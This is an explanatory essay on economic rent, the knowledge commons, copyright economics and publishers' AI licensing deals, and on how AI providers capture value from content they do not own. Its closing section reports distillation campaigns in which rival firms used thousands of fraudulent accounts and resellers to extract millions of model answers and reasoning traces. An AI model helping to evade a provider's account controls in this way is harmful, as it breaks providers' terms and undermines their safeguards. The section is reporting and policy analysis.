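# Who captures the value of shared knowledge: AI providers, rights holders and the people who wrote it

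## What are economic rent and a knowledge commons?

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude learn from text, code and images that other people made. Much of this material is free to read, including encyclopedia articles, forum answers, news stories and software written by volunteers. AI providers, the companies that sell or give access to the models, own little of it and got most of it without paying. Critics say that these companies collect rent on shared knowledge. Critics of copyright and patents have long made a similar complaint about publishers and patent owners, who charge for knowledge that costs almost nothing to pass on. Both complaints borrow the terms "rent" and "commons" from economics, where they have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

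### Rent and quasi-rent

In ordinary speech, rent is whatever a tenant pays a landlord. The British economist David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), used the word only for the part paid for "the original and indestructible powers of the soil". He excluded what a farmer pays for barns, drains and fences, because that is a return on the money spent on them.

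Ricardo's example has three grades of land, which yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) for the same labour and capital. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. Then the population grows and farmers have to plough the 90-quarter land as well. A farmer does equally well by working that land rent-free or by paying 10 quarters to work the best land, so the owner of the best land can charge 10. When the 80-quarter land comes into use, the rent on the best land rises to 20, though its owner has done nothing in the meantime. Brewers and dyers use air and water constantly but pay no rent for them, because there is enough for everyone.

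Economists later extended the idea from land to any resource. David Henderson, in an encyclopedia entry for the online library Econlib, defines rent as payment above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. Someone who earns $150,000 but would stay in the job for $130,000 earns $20,000 of rent, without doing anything wrong.

Some income looks like rent but isn't. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall considered a landowner who has spent years improving a field. The field now brings in more than it costs to work, but Marshall held that the difference is "not a true surplus", because the owner needs it to recover the earlier outlay. He called this income quasi-rent. The economists Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward, quoted in the blog post *Alfred Marshall and hold-up* (2009), describe it as "a recovery of sunk costs".

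Suppose a user pays $20 a month for an AI subscription. Of this, $12 covers the running costs of serving that user (computing, electricity and support staff). Another $5 repays the cost of developing the model, including an ordinary return to the investors who funded it, and the remaining $3 is rent.

Suppose rivals push the price down. At $17 the provider still recovers all its costs and has as much reason as before to build its next model. At $14 it keeps selling, because each subscriber brings in $2 a month more than the service costs to run. But it falls $3 per subscriber short of recovering its development costs each month, so investors will not fund a successor. At $11 it loses money on every subscriber and has reason to stop. Only the $3 above $17 can therefore disappear without harming supply.

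The harm from losing the $5 comes late, so it is easy to miss. Marshall observed that an industry can stay fairly active for a year or more while earning very little beyond its running costs, but in the long run it will die if it fails to pay for its steam engines, just as surely as if it fails to pay for its coal. A low price may therefore mean either that competition has removed the rent or that investors are losing money and will eventually stop investing.

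Alchian and Woodward add that somebody else can take a quasi-rent. Their example is a steel mill that builds next to a power company. Once the mill is built, the power company can raise its price, and the mill will keep running even though it will never recover its construction cost.

Real accounts do not separate the $5 from the $3, and risk and time make the two hard to tell apart. Marshall calculated the return on improvements by counting failures as well as successes, so an AI provider's high profit margin may partly be the reward for a risk that several bankrupt rivals also took. Time matters because rent depends on how quickly others can supply more of the asset. Marshall illustrated this with a shower of meteoric stones harder than diamonds. Their owners earn pure rent if nobody can ever find more, but only an ordinary return if the stones are brittle and anyone can quickly get more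 at a steady cost. Most assets fall between these cases. A model that rivals can match within months is close to the brittle stones, even if it is very profitable when first released.

### Rent seeking

Rent is a kind of income, and rent seeking is spending effort to obtain or protect that income instead of producing more. Henderson's examples include steel producers who press for limits on imports and licensed electricians who lobby to keep out unlicensed ones. He would prefer the term "privilege seeking", because an employee who asks for a raise is also seeking rent in the older sense.

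The American economist Gordon Tullock had the idea of rent-seeking in 1967, before it had a name. Economists at the time measured the harm of a monopoly by the purchases that its high price prevented. They did not count the extra money customers paid as a loss to society, because the monopolist gained it. Measured this way, the harm was tiny. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls two estimates for the United States, of 0.01 and 0.07 per cent of national product. His original paper, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, opens by citing a colleague's worry that someone would conclude from such small estimates "that economics has ceased to be important".

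Tullock answered that people spend real resources to win the transfer. If a firm can earn a monopoly profit of $100 by first spending $99 to get rid of its competitors, it will do so, and its books will show a profit of $1. Similarly, theft only moves goods from one person to another, but the burglar pays for tools and the householder pays for locks. A small reported profit therefore does not prove that the rent was small. If the AI provider in the example spends $2 of its $3 on lobbying for rules that shut out rivals, its accounts will show only $1.

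Anne Krueger reached the same idea independently and named it in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which studied countries where importers needed a government licence. Where officials handed out licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could have good reason to enlarge a plant that was already partly idle. Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds were worth 7.3 per cent of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone were worth about 15 per cent of Turkey's national product in 1968. These figures measure the value of the rents, not what firms spent pursuing them. She did not estimate that spending, and Tullock, according to Henderson, tentatively thought it was not very large in democracies.

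Either side of the dispute over AI can engage in rent seeking. A publisher does so when it lobbies for a longer copyright term, and an AI provider when it lobbies for rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

### Non-rival goods and the knowledge commons

Marshall noticed that land often gains value from people other than its owner. A barren heath becomes valuable when an industrial town grows up next to it, and he suggested calling this part of its value "public value". The complaint against AI providers is that they likewise benefit from value created by millions of writers and programmers. But land differs from text in an important way, because when one person has a farm, there is less land for everyone else, as Marshall pointed out.

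Economists call a good non-rival when one person can use it without leaving less for others. A text is non-rival because it is still whole after a million people have copied it, unlike grass, which is gone once a cow has eaten it. Peter Levine, a researcher on civic life, cites Thomas Jefferson's version of this idea, that "he who receives an idea from me, receives instruction himself without lessening mine".

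Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others, which makes a good rival, and by how hard it is to keep people out. Doughnuts and irrigation systems are both rival, but doughnuts are easy to guard and irrigation systems are hard to guard. Useful knowledge, such as the theory of relativity, is non-rival and hard to guard. A journal subscription is also non-rival, but the publisher can easily keep out people who have not paid. So the fact that copying uses nothing up does not settle who may copy, or rule out other kinds of harm. For example, a writer who loses readers may lose the income that paid for the writing.

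Hess and Ostrom turned to knowledge after studying fisheries, forests and pastures. They define a commons as a resource shared by a group of people and subject to social dilemmas, such as members who take without contributing. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herdsmen who share a pasture will each add cattle until they ruin it. Hess and Ostrom reply that he was describing a pasture without rules, and that many real communities manage shared resources well. They list pollution, failure to sustain the resource, and enclosure as threats to knowledge, which is seldom harmed by overuse. Enclosure means turning a shared resource into one whose owner can exclude or charge others.

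*Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) quotes the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's definition, under which a commons exists where government refrains from giving anyone the main say over the use of a resource. Hess and Ostrom themselves count a university library as a commons because it is a shared resource. Under Benkler's definition, the subscription journals in that library are not a commons, because each publisher decides who may copy them. Benkler's definition is more useful for working out who owes money to whom, and under it the knowledge commons is the knowledge that many people produce and anyone may use.

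Benkler also explained how people produce it. The astronomer P. K. G. Williams (2026) summarises the theory in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*. Some goods, like an operating system or an encyclopedia, need many small contributions from people with different expertise. Loosely organised groups can make such goods more efficiently than a firm or a market can, provided that someone checks the contributions and rejects the bad ones. Benkler's examples include open-source software and Wikipedia, and he regarded science as the most important one.

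### Four kinds of content

AI models learn from material well outside this commons. It falls into four kinds, which differ in who, if anyone, can refuse permission.

Public domain works have no owner who can object, because copyright has expired or never applied. Ricardo's *Principles* is in the public domain.

Openly licensed works have owners, who have given everyone permission in advance to use them, usually on conditions. Wikipedia's contributors ask for credit and for adaptations to carry the same licence. The GNU General Public License, a common licence for free software, lets anyone alter a program but requires anyone who distributes the altered version to pass on the same freedoms.

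Much of the web is free to read but copyrighted, including news sites without a paywall, blogs, forum posts and artists' portfolios. The owners of these works let people view them but have not given up the right to control copying. Courts and legislatures are still deciding whether training a model requires the owners' permission.

Paywalled works are ones the owner sells, and pirated works are ones somebody has copied and posted without permission. Hess and Ostrom's book on the commons was for sale, and MIT Press reserved all rights in it, including the right to store it in a retrieval system.

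Only public domain and openly licensed works are plainly a commons, but a single training dataset can hold all four kinds. According to an essay on the site Bot Populi, OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on filtered parts of Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), a second set of web pages called WebText, books, and Wikipedia. OpenAI has also stated in a legal filing, quoted by Williams, that training today's leading models without copyrighted material "would be impossible".

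Much argument about AI and the commons fails to distinguish between the four. Williams treats nearly the whole internet as the commons that AI providers exploit, and cites a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and book authors to show how little money has come back to the people who built it. But those books were under copyright, so the money went to people with a legal claim, and none of it was a payment for Wikipedia or Linux. The opposite mistake, which suits AI providers, is to treat everything online as being like Ricardo's air and water because it is there to read. That is right for a public domain novel, but for a newspaper article it assumes the point in dispute.

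The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. A newspaper's owner can sign a contract and send an invoice, but nobody can sign for everyone who ever corrected a Wikipedia article. Any return to those contributors would have to be collective, such as money for the servers and staff that keep the site running.

### Training use and retrieval use

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, software gives the model pieces of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each attempt to improve the next prediction. After many billions of adjustments, the numbers hold statistical patterns from the text, and the model can run without the text itself, though it can sometimes reproduce passages. This is called training use, and it happens before any customer asks a question. Retrieval use happens when a customer asks one. If someone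 asks who won yesterday's election, the system searches the web, fetches a few news stories, and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The provider can count each fetch and link to the page, but it is much harder to determine what any one article contributed through training. The same article can be used in both ways, and permission for one use does not imply permission for the other.

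### Two prices

Whether AI providers are behaving fairly involves two questions. The first is whether users pay a fair price for access. A price is fair if it is close to the cost of providing access, including development, and if buyers get similar terms. It is extractive if market power keeps it well above that cost, or if the seller sets it to take most of what each buyer gains. The second question is what AI providers pay for content, and whether that money reaches the creators who made the works or stops with rights holders such as publishers.

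The $20 subscription shows that the two can move independently. In each case below, running cost and development still come to $17.

| Invented case | User pays | Creators receive | Provider's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original subscription | $20 | $0 | $3 |
| Competition removes the rent | $17 | $0 | $0 |
| The provider pays creators out of its rent | $20 | $2 | $1 |
| Competition, with payment to creators | $19 | $2 | $0 |

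At $17, the subscription is about as good a deal as users could get, but creators receive nothing. The $19 subscription is just as fairly priced, because the cost of the service now includes paying for content. A low price for users therefore does not settle the question of payment to creators. The price may even be low partly because creators were not paid.

Free content does not guarantee cheap access to AI. Ricardo argued that if landlords gave up all their rent, corn would cost the same as before and some farmers would "live like gentlemen". The price of corn depended on the cost of growing it on the worst land in use, so farmers would keep the saving. Similarly, an AI provider without serious competitors can keep the money it saves if creators waive their fees.

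The two questions may still be connected, because creators are also users, and cheap AI might compensate the public for what it wrote. Williams considers a version of this argument, in which AI companies resemble fertiliser companies that make everyone's fields more productive, but is wary of it because the companies seek fortunes while most scholarship is not done for profit. The argument is stronger for Wikipedia, whose contributors agreed that anyone could use their work without paying. Cheap access for everyone is close to what they hoped for, if the provider also respects the licence. Novelists and newspapers agreed to no such exchange. Cheap subscriptions also bring the most benefit to the people who use AI most, who may not have written any of the content.

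## How does intellectual property produce rents, and who receives them?

Copyright and patents are the older way of making users pay for knowledge. A novelist may spend a year writing a book that anyone can copy for little more than the price of paper. If copying is legal, rival printers will undercut one another until the book sells for about what a copy costs to make, and the novelist will earn nothing. A copyright or patent lets its owner forbid copying for a limited time and so charge more than the cost of a copy. In return, everyone may use the work freely once the term ends.

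Copyright covers only the expression in a work, such as its wording, so anyone may write another book about the same idea. A patent covers the invention itself, even against someone who later invents it independently, but it generally expires 20 years after the application. A patent on the only drug for a disease can keep every close substitute off the market, while the copyright in a thriller leaves thousands of other thrillers on sale. *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 2004) compares copyright to a carmaker's exclusive right to its own brand name, which few people would call power over the car market.

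### When the income is rent

Suppose a publisher spends $40,000 on a book, including the author's fee. Each copy then costs $2 to print and sells for $10. If 5,000 people buy it, the publisher earns $40,000 above its printing costs and just gets its money back. That income is quasi-rent, and the publisher would not have commissioned the book without the prospect of it.

Suppose a publisher spends $40,000 on each book, and one book earns $160,000 from 20,000 buyers. How much of the $120,000 surplus is rent depends on how many of the publisher's other books fail. If only one book in four sells and the other three earn nothing, the successful book has to bring in $160,000 for the publisher to break even on all four, so none of the surplus is rent. If one book in two sells, the publisher needs $80,000 to break even, and the other $80,000 is rent.

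So the incentive theory justifies control over only part of a work's value. *A Law and Political Economy of Intellectual Property*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, puts the limit at the producer's costs, adjusted for risk and for the time the money was tied up. Liebowitz and Margolis, who defend copyright, agree that any payment beyond what it took to get the work made is unnecessary. They consider losing some readers to high prices unavoidable up to that point, since the book would not otherwise exist, but beyond it the loss is waste.

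### The 1998 extension

That point is hard to locate from a publisher's accounts. A change in the law makes it easier, because it alters the income from a work but not what the work cost to create. In 1998 the US Congress extended copyright from 50 to 70 years after the author's death, for existing works as well as new ones. Eric Eldred, who put out-of-copyright books on the internet, challenged the law in the Supreme Court. Seventeen economists, ranging in outlook from Kenneth Arrow to Milton Friedman, filed a brief supporting him.

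The brief, by Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues (2002), *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998*, rests on a short calculation. Money that arrives later is worth less today. At an interest rate of 7 per cent a year, $1 due next year is worth about 93 cents now, and $1 due in *n* years is worth $1 divided by 1.07 to the power *n*. Take an author who writes a book and lives another 30 years. The old law gave 80 years of royalties and the new one gives 100. If the book earns a steady $1,000 a year, the first 80 years are worth

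$1,000 × (1 − 1/1.07⁸⁰) ÷ 0.07 ≈ $14,220

in today's money. The next 20 years add about $47, or 0.33 per cent.

The gain from the extension depends on the interest rate, but not enough to justify it. The gain is 1.28 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent, and 0.04 per cent at 10 per cent. Even these figures are probably too high, because few books earn a steady income for a century. Akerlof and colleagues cite a study of the older system, in which owners had to renew their copyrights. Fewer than 15 per cent did so, although renewal cost only a few dollars.

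The copyright extension could not encourage anyone to write works that already existed. Akerlof and colleagues call the extra income from those works a windfall, which readers pay and owners receive. The extension is slightly worse than a pure transfer, because the higher price also deters some readers who would have paid the cost of making a copy, and owners gain nothing from those readers' loss.

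By the same formula, the owners of copyrights about to expire seem to have had the most reason to want the law. If a book earned $1,000 a year and its copyright was about to run out, the extra 20 years began at once and were worth about $10,600 to the owner, more than 200 times what they were worth to a new book's author. Tullock expected people to spend real money pursuing prizes of this kind.

The extension also raised the cost of making new works out of old ones. A documentary maker who wants to use historical footage must find each owner and agree a price, and any of them can refuse. Owners of very old works are often the hardest to trace.

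Liebowitz and Margolis, writing after the Supreme Court ruled against Eldred, accept that the extension for existing works makes little sense as an incentive to create, though they think ownership may lead to better management of old works. They disagree with the brief about new works. They argue that the benefit to the public depends on how many more books people write, not on how much more each author earns. If many would-be authors are almost indifferent between writing and some other job, a tiny rise in royalties could produce a lot of books, and readers would benefit immediately.

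That could happen, but only if many writers' decisions depended on a gain of 0.33 per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis present it only as a possibility and do not claim that the extension was clearly efficient. Their data also show that the few books that sell well when new tend to keep their value for a long time. This is a fair objection to the idea that old books are worthless, but it does not raise the 0.33 per cent figure, which already assumes that a book never loses value.

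### The case against intellectual monopoly

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine would go much further than shortening the term. In *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008), they distinguish the right to own and sell the copies you have made from the right to control what buyers do with those copies, including whether they make more. Copyright and patents combine these two rights. Boldrin and Levine would keep the first and abolish the second, which they call intellectual monopoly.

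Boldrin and Levine argue that creators would still earn money without intellectual property, because nobody can copy a work without first getting hold of one. Early copies are scarce, and a buyer who plans to reproduce the work will pay more for one. British authors in the nineteenth century had no copyright in the United States, yet American publishers paid them for early proofs in order to print first. Boldrin and Levine weigh this income against the harms of monopoly, which include blocked improvements as well as high prices. In their best-known example, they argue that James Watt's steam engine patent held back rival designs until it expired in 1800.

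The usual defence of intellectual property is that the head start from selling first is too short. Akerlof and colleagues, though they opposed the 1998 copyright extension, hold that without copyright a competitor can quickly copy a work, and the price may fall before the author has recovered its cost. How much this matters depends on the product. Early proofs were valuable when a book had to cross the Atlantic by ship, but anyone can copy a digital file in seconds. Abolishing intellectual property is hard to justify for a drug that costs a great deal to test and little to manufacture. It is easier to justify for research papers and open-source software, since many of the people who produce them have a salary or some other reason to do so.

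The arithmetic of 1998 supports shortening copyright terms but not abolishing copyright. At a 7 per cent discount rate, the first 30 years of a steady royalty account for about 87 per cent of the value of 80 years. Cutting the term to 30 years would therefore preserve most of the incentive, but without copyright, authors would have only what they could earn from their head start.

### The second enclosure movement

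The law has mostly moved the other way. Governments have created or enlarged property rights in things that many people had thought nobody could own, such as gene sequences, business methods and collections of facts. In a 2003 article, the legal scholar James Boyle called this trend "the second enclosure movement", after the first, in which landowners fenced off England's common fields and pastures over several centuries.

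Boyle pointed out that the usual defence of the first enclosure, that fencing common land prevented overgrazing, does not apply to non-rival goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others. The only remaining defence is that intellectual property rights give people an incentive to create. But incentives also count against these rights, because authors and inventors build on earlier work, and each new right that rewards one of them raises costs for others.

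The enclosure metaphor suits some cases better than others. The 1998 law kept existing books out of the public domain for another 20 years, which is close to fencing a common. A copyright in a new novel takes nothing from anyone, because the novel did not exist before. *A Law and Political Economy of Intellectual Property* attributes the general drift toward enclosure to market pressure to turn more uses of information into something owners can sell, and warns courts to guard against "rights creep". Training AI models has become one of those uses, though a piece in Bot Populi argues that the AI firms are themselves the enclosers.

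### Academic publishers' AI licences

The right to exclude others from using a work earns money for whoever owns that right, and in academic publishing the owner is often not the author. Researchers commonly write articles as part of a salaried job and receive no fee from the journal. West (2026), in *The Uneasy New (Artificial Intelligence) Relationships*, describes attribution as their currency, because it counts towards tenure and promotion. Their contracts often give the publisher broad rights over the text, so publishers had articles to sell when AI companies wanted good training material.

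Taylor & Francis, which owns the Routledge imprint, made a $10 million deal with Microsoft. It later said it would earn $75 million from two AI partnerships, according to The Bookseller's *Wiley set to earn $44m from AI rights deals*. Taylor & Francis's parent company, Informa (2026), reports income of more than $75 million from one-off "data access" contracts in 2024 and a lower amount in 2025. At the exchange rates of the time, $75 million was about 8 per cent of Taylor & Francis's 2024 revenue.

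Wiley earned $23 million from its first AI deal. Its AI licences brought in $40 million in the 2025 financial year, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025), and another $29 million in the first quarter of the 2026 financial year. AI-related revenue for the full 2026 financial year, which ended in April, was $49 million. The total has now passed $110 million, according to Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’*.

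The amount that authors at either company received does not seem to be public. West writes that publishers have signed such deals "without paying authors", and some Taylor & Francis authors complained that they got nothing extra. Taylor & Francis told Times Higher Education that the Microsoft agreement protected authors' right to royalties under their contracts. Wiley also said it pays according to contract, but it keeps the terms confidential. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a contract can entitle an author to a very small share or none.

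Other publishers have been more open about the amounts:

- Johns Hopkins University Press told authors in 2025 to expect less than $100 per title for each licence, The Baltimore Banner reported. The press has a backlist of about 3,000 titles, so even if every author took part, they would share less than $300,000 per licence.
- Bloomsbury offered a 20 per cent royalty to authors who opted in, according to Friedman, in *Bloomsbury notifies authors about AI licensing deal*.
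- JSTOR, a digital archive of journals, proposed a 60–40 split between the journals and itself, with no way for individual authors to opt out. The American Association of University Professors, whose magazine had about 39 million words in the archive, declined. AAUP's *Intellectual Property and Brainpower Versus AI in Academic Publishing* mentions that a publisher negotiating alone might get a thousandth of a penny per word. At that price the magazine's whole archive would have fetched $390.

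Whether authors can refuse AI licensing also depends on the publisher. Cambridge University Press asked its authors to opt in. Wiley offered no opt-out, arguing that doing so would support AI developers' claim that licensing cannot work at scale. An editor at Taylor & Francis told a Routledge author that the standard contract does not let authors opt out of particular uses, according to the author's account in TAA's *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI* (2024).

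Some academics reply that nobody had AI training in mind when they signed their contracts. Eve (2024) has some sympathy with their moral complaint but doubts that Routledge authors have a contractual one, because they had typically granted the right to publish in any format, worldwide and for ever.

Most of this money resembles the 1998 windfall. The publishers were selling access to books and articles that already existed, so the fees cannot have prompted anyone to write them. The fees could encourage future work if authors or publishers expect more of them. But an expected fee of less than $100 gives an author little reason to write another book, and a publisher's share helps only if the publisher spends it on new work.

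### Would stronger copyright help creators?

Many writers and artists want the law to require AI companies to get permission before training on their work. The novelist Cory Doctorow, a longtime critic of large media and technology companies, argues that this would mostly enrich intermediaries. He compares giving creators more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies will take. A writer who needs a publisher must accept the publisher's terms, so if the law creates a valuable new right, the publisher will demand it in the next contract.

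White, in *Wait, not like that*, similarly argues from her experience as a freelance writer that the more restrictive the rights in a work, the more reason powerful companies have to bargain them away from its author. Some of her contracts forbid her to republish her own articles. Techdirt's *Juicy Licensing Deals With AI Companies* cites the Wiley deals as evidence that publishers who sue AI companies in the name of creators care little about those creators.

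Defenders of copyright answer that without an enforceable right there would be nothing to bargain over. Copyhype (2025), a blog on copyright law, argues that AI companies should pay authors just as they pay engineers, chip makers and electricity suppliers. It blames the companies for the lack of a working market. Meta, for example, began to seek licences for books but gave up after finding most of the books on a pirate site.

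The same article disputes the claim that licensing would leave AI to the richest firms. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars scanning printed books, which few newcomers could afford. A licensing market might let smaller firms buy ready-made datasets instead. The article also quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Barnett, who says that if nobody can charge for content, only large companies that make their money elsewhere will be able to fund it.

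This is a good reply to people who would abolish the right, but it doesn't answer Doctorow's objection. An enforceable right may well increase what AI companies pay, but the author's share depends on the contract, and contracts differ widely under the same copyright law. HarperCollins, a general publisher, licensed books for $5,000 each and offered half to every author who agreed. The Authors Guild, in *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, explains that general publishers' contracts typically leave all unlisted rights with the author, so HarperCollins had to ask. An author there could get $2,500, compared with less than $100 at Johns Hopkins. Part of the gap may reflect what AI companies will pay for different kinds of book, but the HarperCollins authors also still owned rights that the publisher needed.

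The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, argues in The Bookseller's *Academic publishers and AI one year on* that a publisher licensing its list in bulk is at most an agent and should keep no more than 20 per cent of the licensing income. Bloomsbury pays its authors 20 per cent of that income.

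## How can AI providers capture value from content they do not own?

A publisher can sell an AI licence because the law lets it forbid copying. An AI provider has no such right over the web pages it trains on, and its rivals can use them too. Williams points out that AI companies all reuse the same basic datasets, such as Common Crawl. The complaint that providers earn rent on shared knowledge is therefore puzzling. Ricardo observed that brewers pay nothing for air because there is enough for everyone. If ten companies can each turn the same text into a similar model, competition should push the price of access down to the cost of computing and development, and none of them will earn rent on the text.

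A provider that does earn rent must therefore have something its rivals lack, even if the text itself is free to all of them.

### Why content is cheap to buy

Suppose a provider wants to train a model on a million blogs. Leaving out any one blog would barely affect the model, so the provider will pay that blog's owner almost nothing. If all the owners refused together, the model might be noticeably worse, and the provider would pay a good deal to avoid that. Because the owners do not act together, each can charge only for what one more blog adds, and the provider pays far less in total than the collection is worth to it.

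The economist Kenneth Arrow described another obstacle in 1962. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to buy it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. For example, an engineer who has worked out why a factory's machines keep failing cannot prove the explanation is valuable without giving it away. Copyright and patents reduce the problem because an owner can show a work to a buyer and still forbid copying. But copyright doesn't cover facts and ideas, so a newspaper that publishes a scoop cannot stop others from reporting the same fact in their own words.

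AI providers largely avoid the paradox. A provider can let people try its model for free because a few answers show how useful the model is without giving it away, so customers have to return to the provider for more answers.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) builds on Arrow's work and starts from the rule that competition pushes a price towards the cost of supplying one more unit, which for information is close to zero. Intellectual property and the difficulty of getting useful insights out of complicated material have helped people earn money from information anyway. A specialist could make a living by reading and understanding what few others had time for. AI removes much of that difficulty, and it also makes the unprotected ideas in copyrighted works easier to use. Information may then become more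 valuable to society while its producers can charge less. Vincent and colleagues expect the gains to go to those best able to act on the information, who are those with the most capital. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", money, information and market power end up with a few actors or even one.

Vincent and colleagues are more convincing about the falling price than about who gains from it. If a hundred firms can all analyse the same public information cheaply, they will compete to sell the results, and most of the benefit will go to their customers. Aggregators keep that benefit only where few firms can aggregate the information. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the size of a pool of capital and its returns has been an open question, though they expect that with AI, larger pools will earn higher returns.

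Suppose the text behind a $20 subscription is worth $2 a month per subscriber to an AI provider that pays nothing for it. If every rival also gets the text free, competition forces the provider to pass the $2 on to users. The provider can keep the $2 if it has few rivals, or if newcomers have to pay for the text it got free.

Paywalls meant to stop AI providers could protect the ones that arrived first. *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026), written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, warns that publishers may put more and more of the web behind paywalls. Perault thinks startups would suffer most, because they cannot afford expensive licences and have no large stores of private data. An established provider that copied the pages while they were open would have content that newcomers could no longer get for free.

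### Computing power, staff and distribution

The economist David Teece explained in 1986 why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. The British company EMI brought the CT scanner to the American market in 1973 but left the business about eight years later. Hospitals needed training and servicing for the complicated machine, and competitors such as General Electric were better placed to provide them. Teece concluded that when an invention is easy to copy, much of the profit goes to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it, which he called complementary assets.

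Text on the open web is very easy to copy. So by Teece's reasoning, the money should go to the owners of scarce computing power, the few researchers who know how to train the best models, and companies that already reach many customers. A firm that makes a popular phone or office program can offer its model to its existing customers without persuading them to sign up for something new.

The AI provider may not own these assets. If it leases its chips and has to outbid rivals for its researchers, the chip makers and researchers may collect the rent. In the subscription example, part of the $12 running cost could be rent earned by a chip maker, although the provider would record all of it as an expense. A provider may therefore make little or no profit while others in its industry earn a great deal of rent.

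Some of that income is quasi-rent, because it is a return on money already invested in data centres and chip factories. The rest lasts only until supply catches up with demand, as in Marshall's example of the meteoric stones.

### Secret models and private conversations

A provider also has the trained model. Most leading providers keep their models' parameters on their own servers and let customers see only the answers. The maker of an open-weight model gives up this advantage, because anyone can download the model and run it.

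Secrecy can protect a model with no time limit and without its owner publishing how it works, whereas a patent requires publication and expires after about 20 years. But secrecy stops protecting the model as soon as rivals build something just as good. Vincent and colleagues expect firms to rely on secrecy more as AI makes public information easier to exploit. The public would then lose some of the benefit it now gets by accident from private research.

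Providers can also learn from their customers. Vincent and Pham's *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* gives the example of someone fixing a software bug. On Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, anyone could read the question and its solution, and download the site's data. Someone who fixes the bug with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, may instead leave the record on the provider's servers, where rivals cannot copy it. The record can be more useful than a forum post because it shows what the agent tried and what happened each time. If the provider trains its next model on such records, the model may improve and attract more users, who produce more records.

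Providers' own rules limit what they can use. Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists the conversations the company may train on: those that users submit as feedback, those it flags for breaking its usage policy, and those that users have agreed to share. OpenAI's *Business Terms* promise business customers that the company will not use their content to improve its services. The advantage therefore comes mostly from individual users, though businesses probably have much of the most valuable material. It is hard to judge from outside how much the models improve as a result.

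### Contract terms and distillation

Under OpenAI's terms, business customers own the answers they receive but may not use them to develop competing AI models. The terms allow small exceptions, such as a program that sorts a company's own data and that the company does not distribute. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* similarly forbid customers to use its service to build a competing product or train a competing model. Customers may generally still put an answer in a book and sell the book.

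The rule is aimed at distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This works better if the company can get the stronger model to write out its reasoning step by step. The company can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts. Distillation brings Arrow's paradox back for the provider, because several million answers together may reveal a good part of what was expensive to develop, even though a single answer reveals almost nothing.

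Intellectual property law does little to prevent this. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, goes through the possibilities under US law:

- Copyright does not protect the answers as the provider's property, because an AI system cannot be an author.
- Distillation does not, by itself, copy a patented method.
- Trade secret law covers only what the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and anyone with an account can see ordinary answers.

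Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, breaking a website's terms is not usually a computer crime either, although using false accounts to get around a ban might be. That leaves providers with contracts, which bind only the people who agreed to them, and with their own efforts to spot and block suspicious customers.

Such efforts have not stopped every rival. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the companies reached it through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of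 its release.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made a broader accusation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The US agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their strategy. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) says that figure had convinced markets that a leading model could be built very cheaply.

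The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 first came out in January 2025, months before either of them. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. It is also uncertain how much distillation contributed to DeepSeek's models. Sokhansanj, writing before the advisory, noted that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than the other two companies, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. American companies distil each other's models too. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had done so with OpenAI's, at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally do.

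The complaint about the $5.6 million also applies to the American companies, whose development budgets leave out the cost of writing most of the books, articles and code they trained on. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes American firms calling for action against foreign copying while defending their own data collection as fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese expert who calls Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

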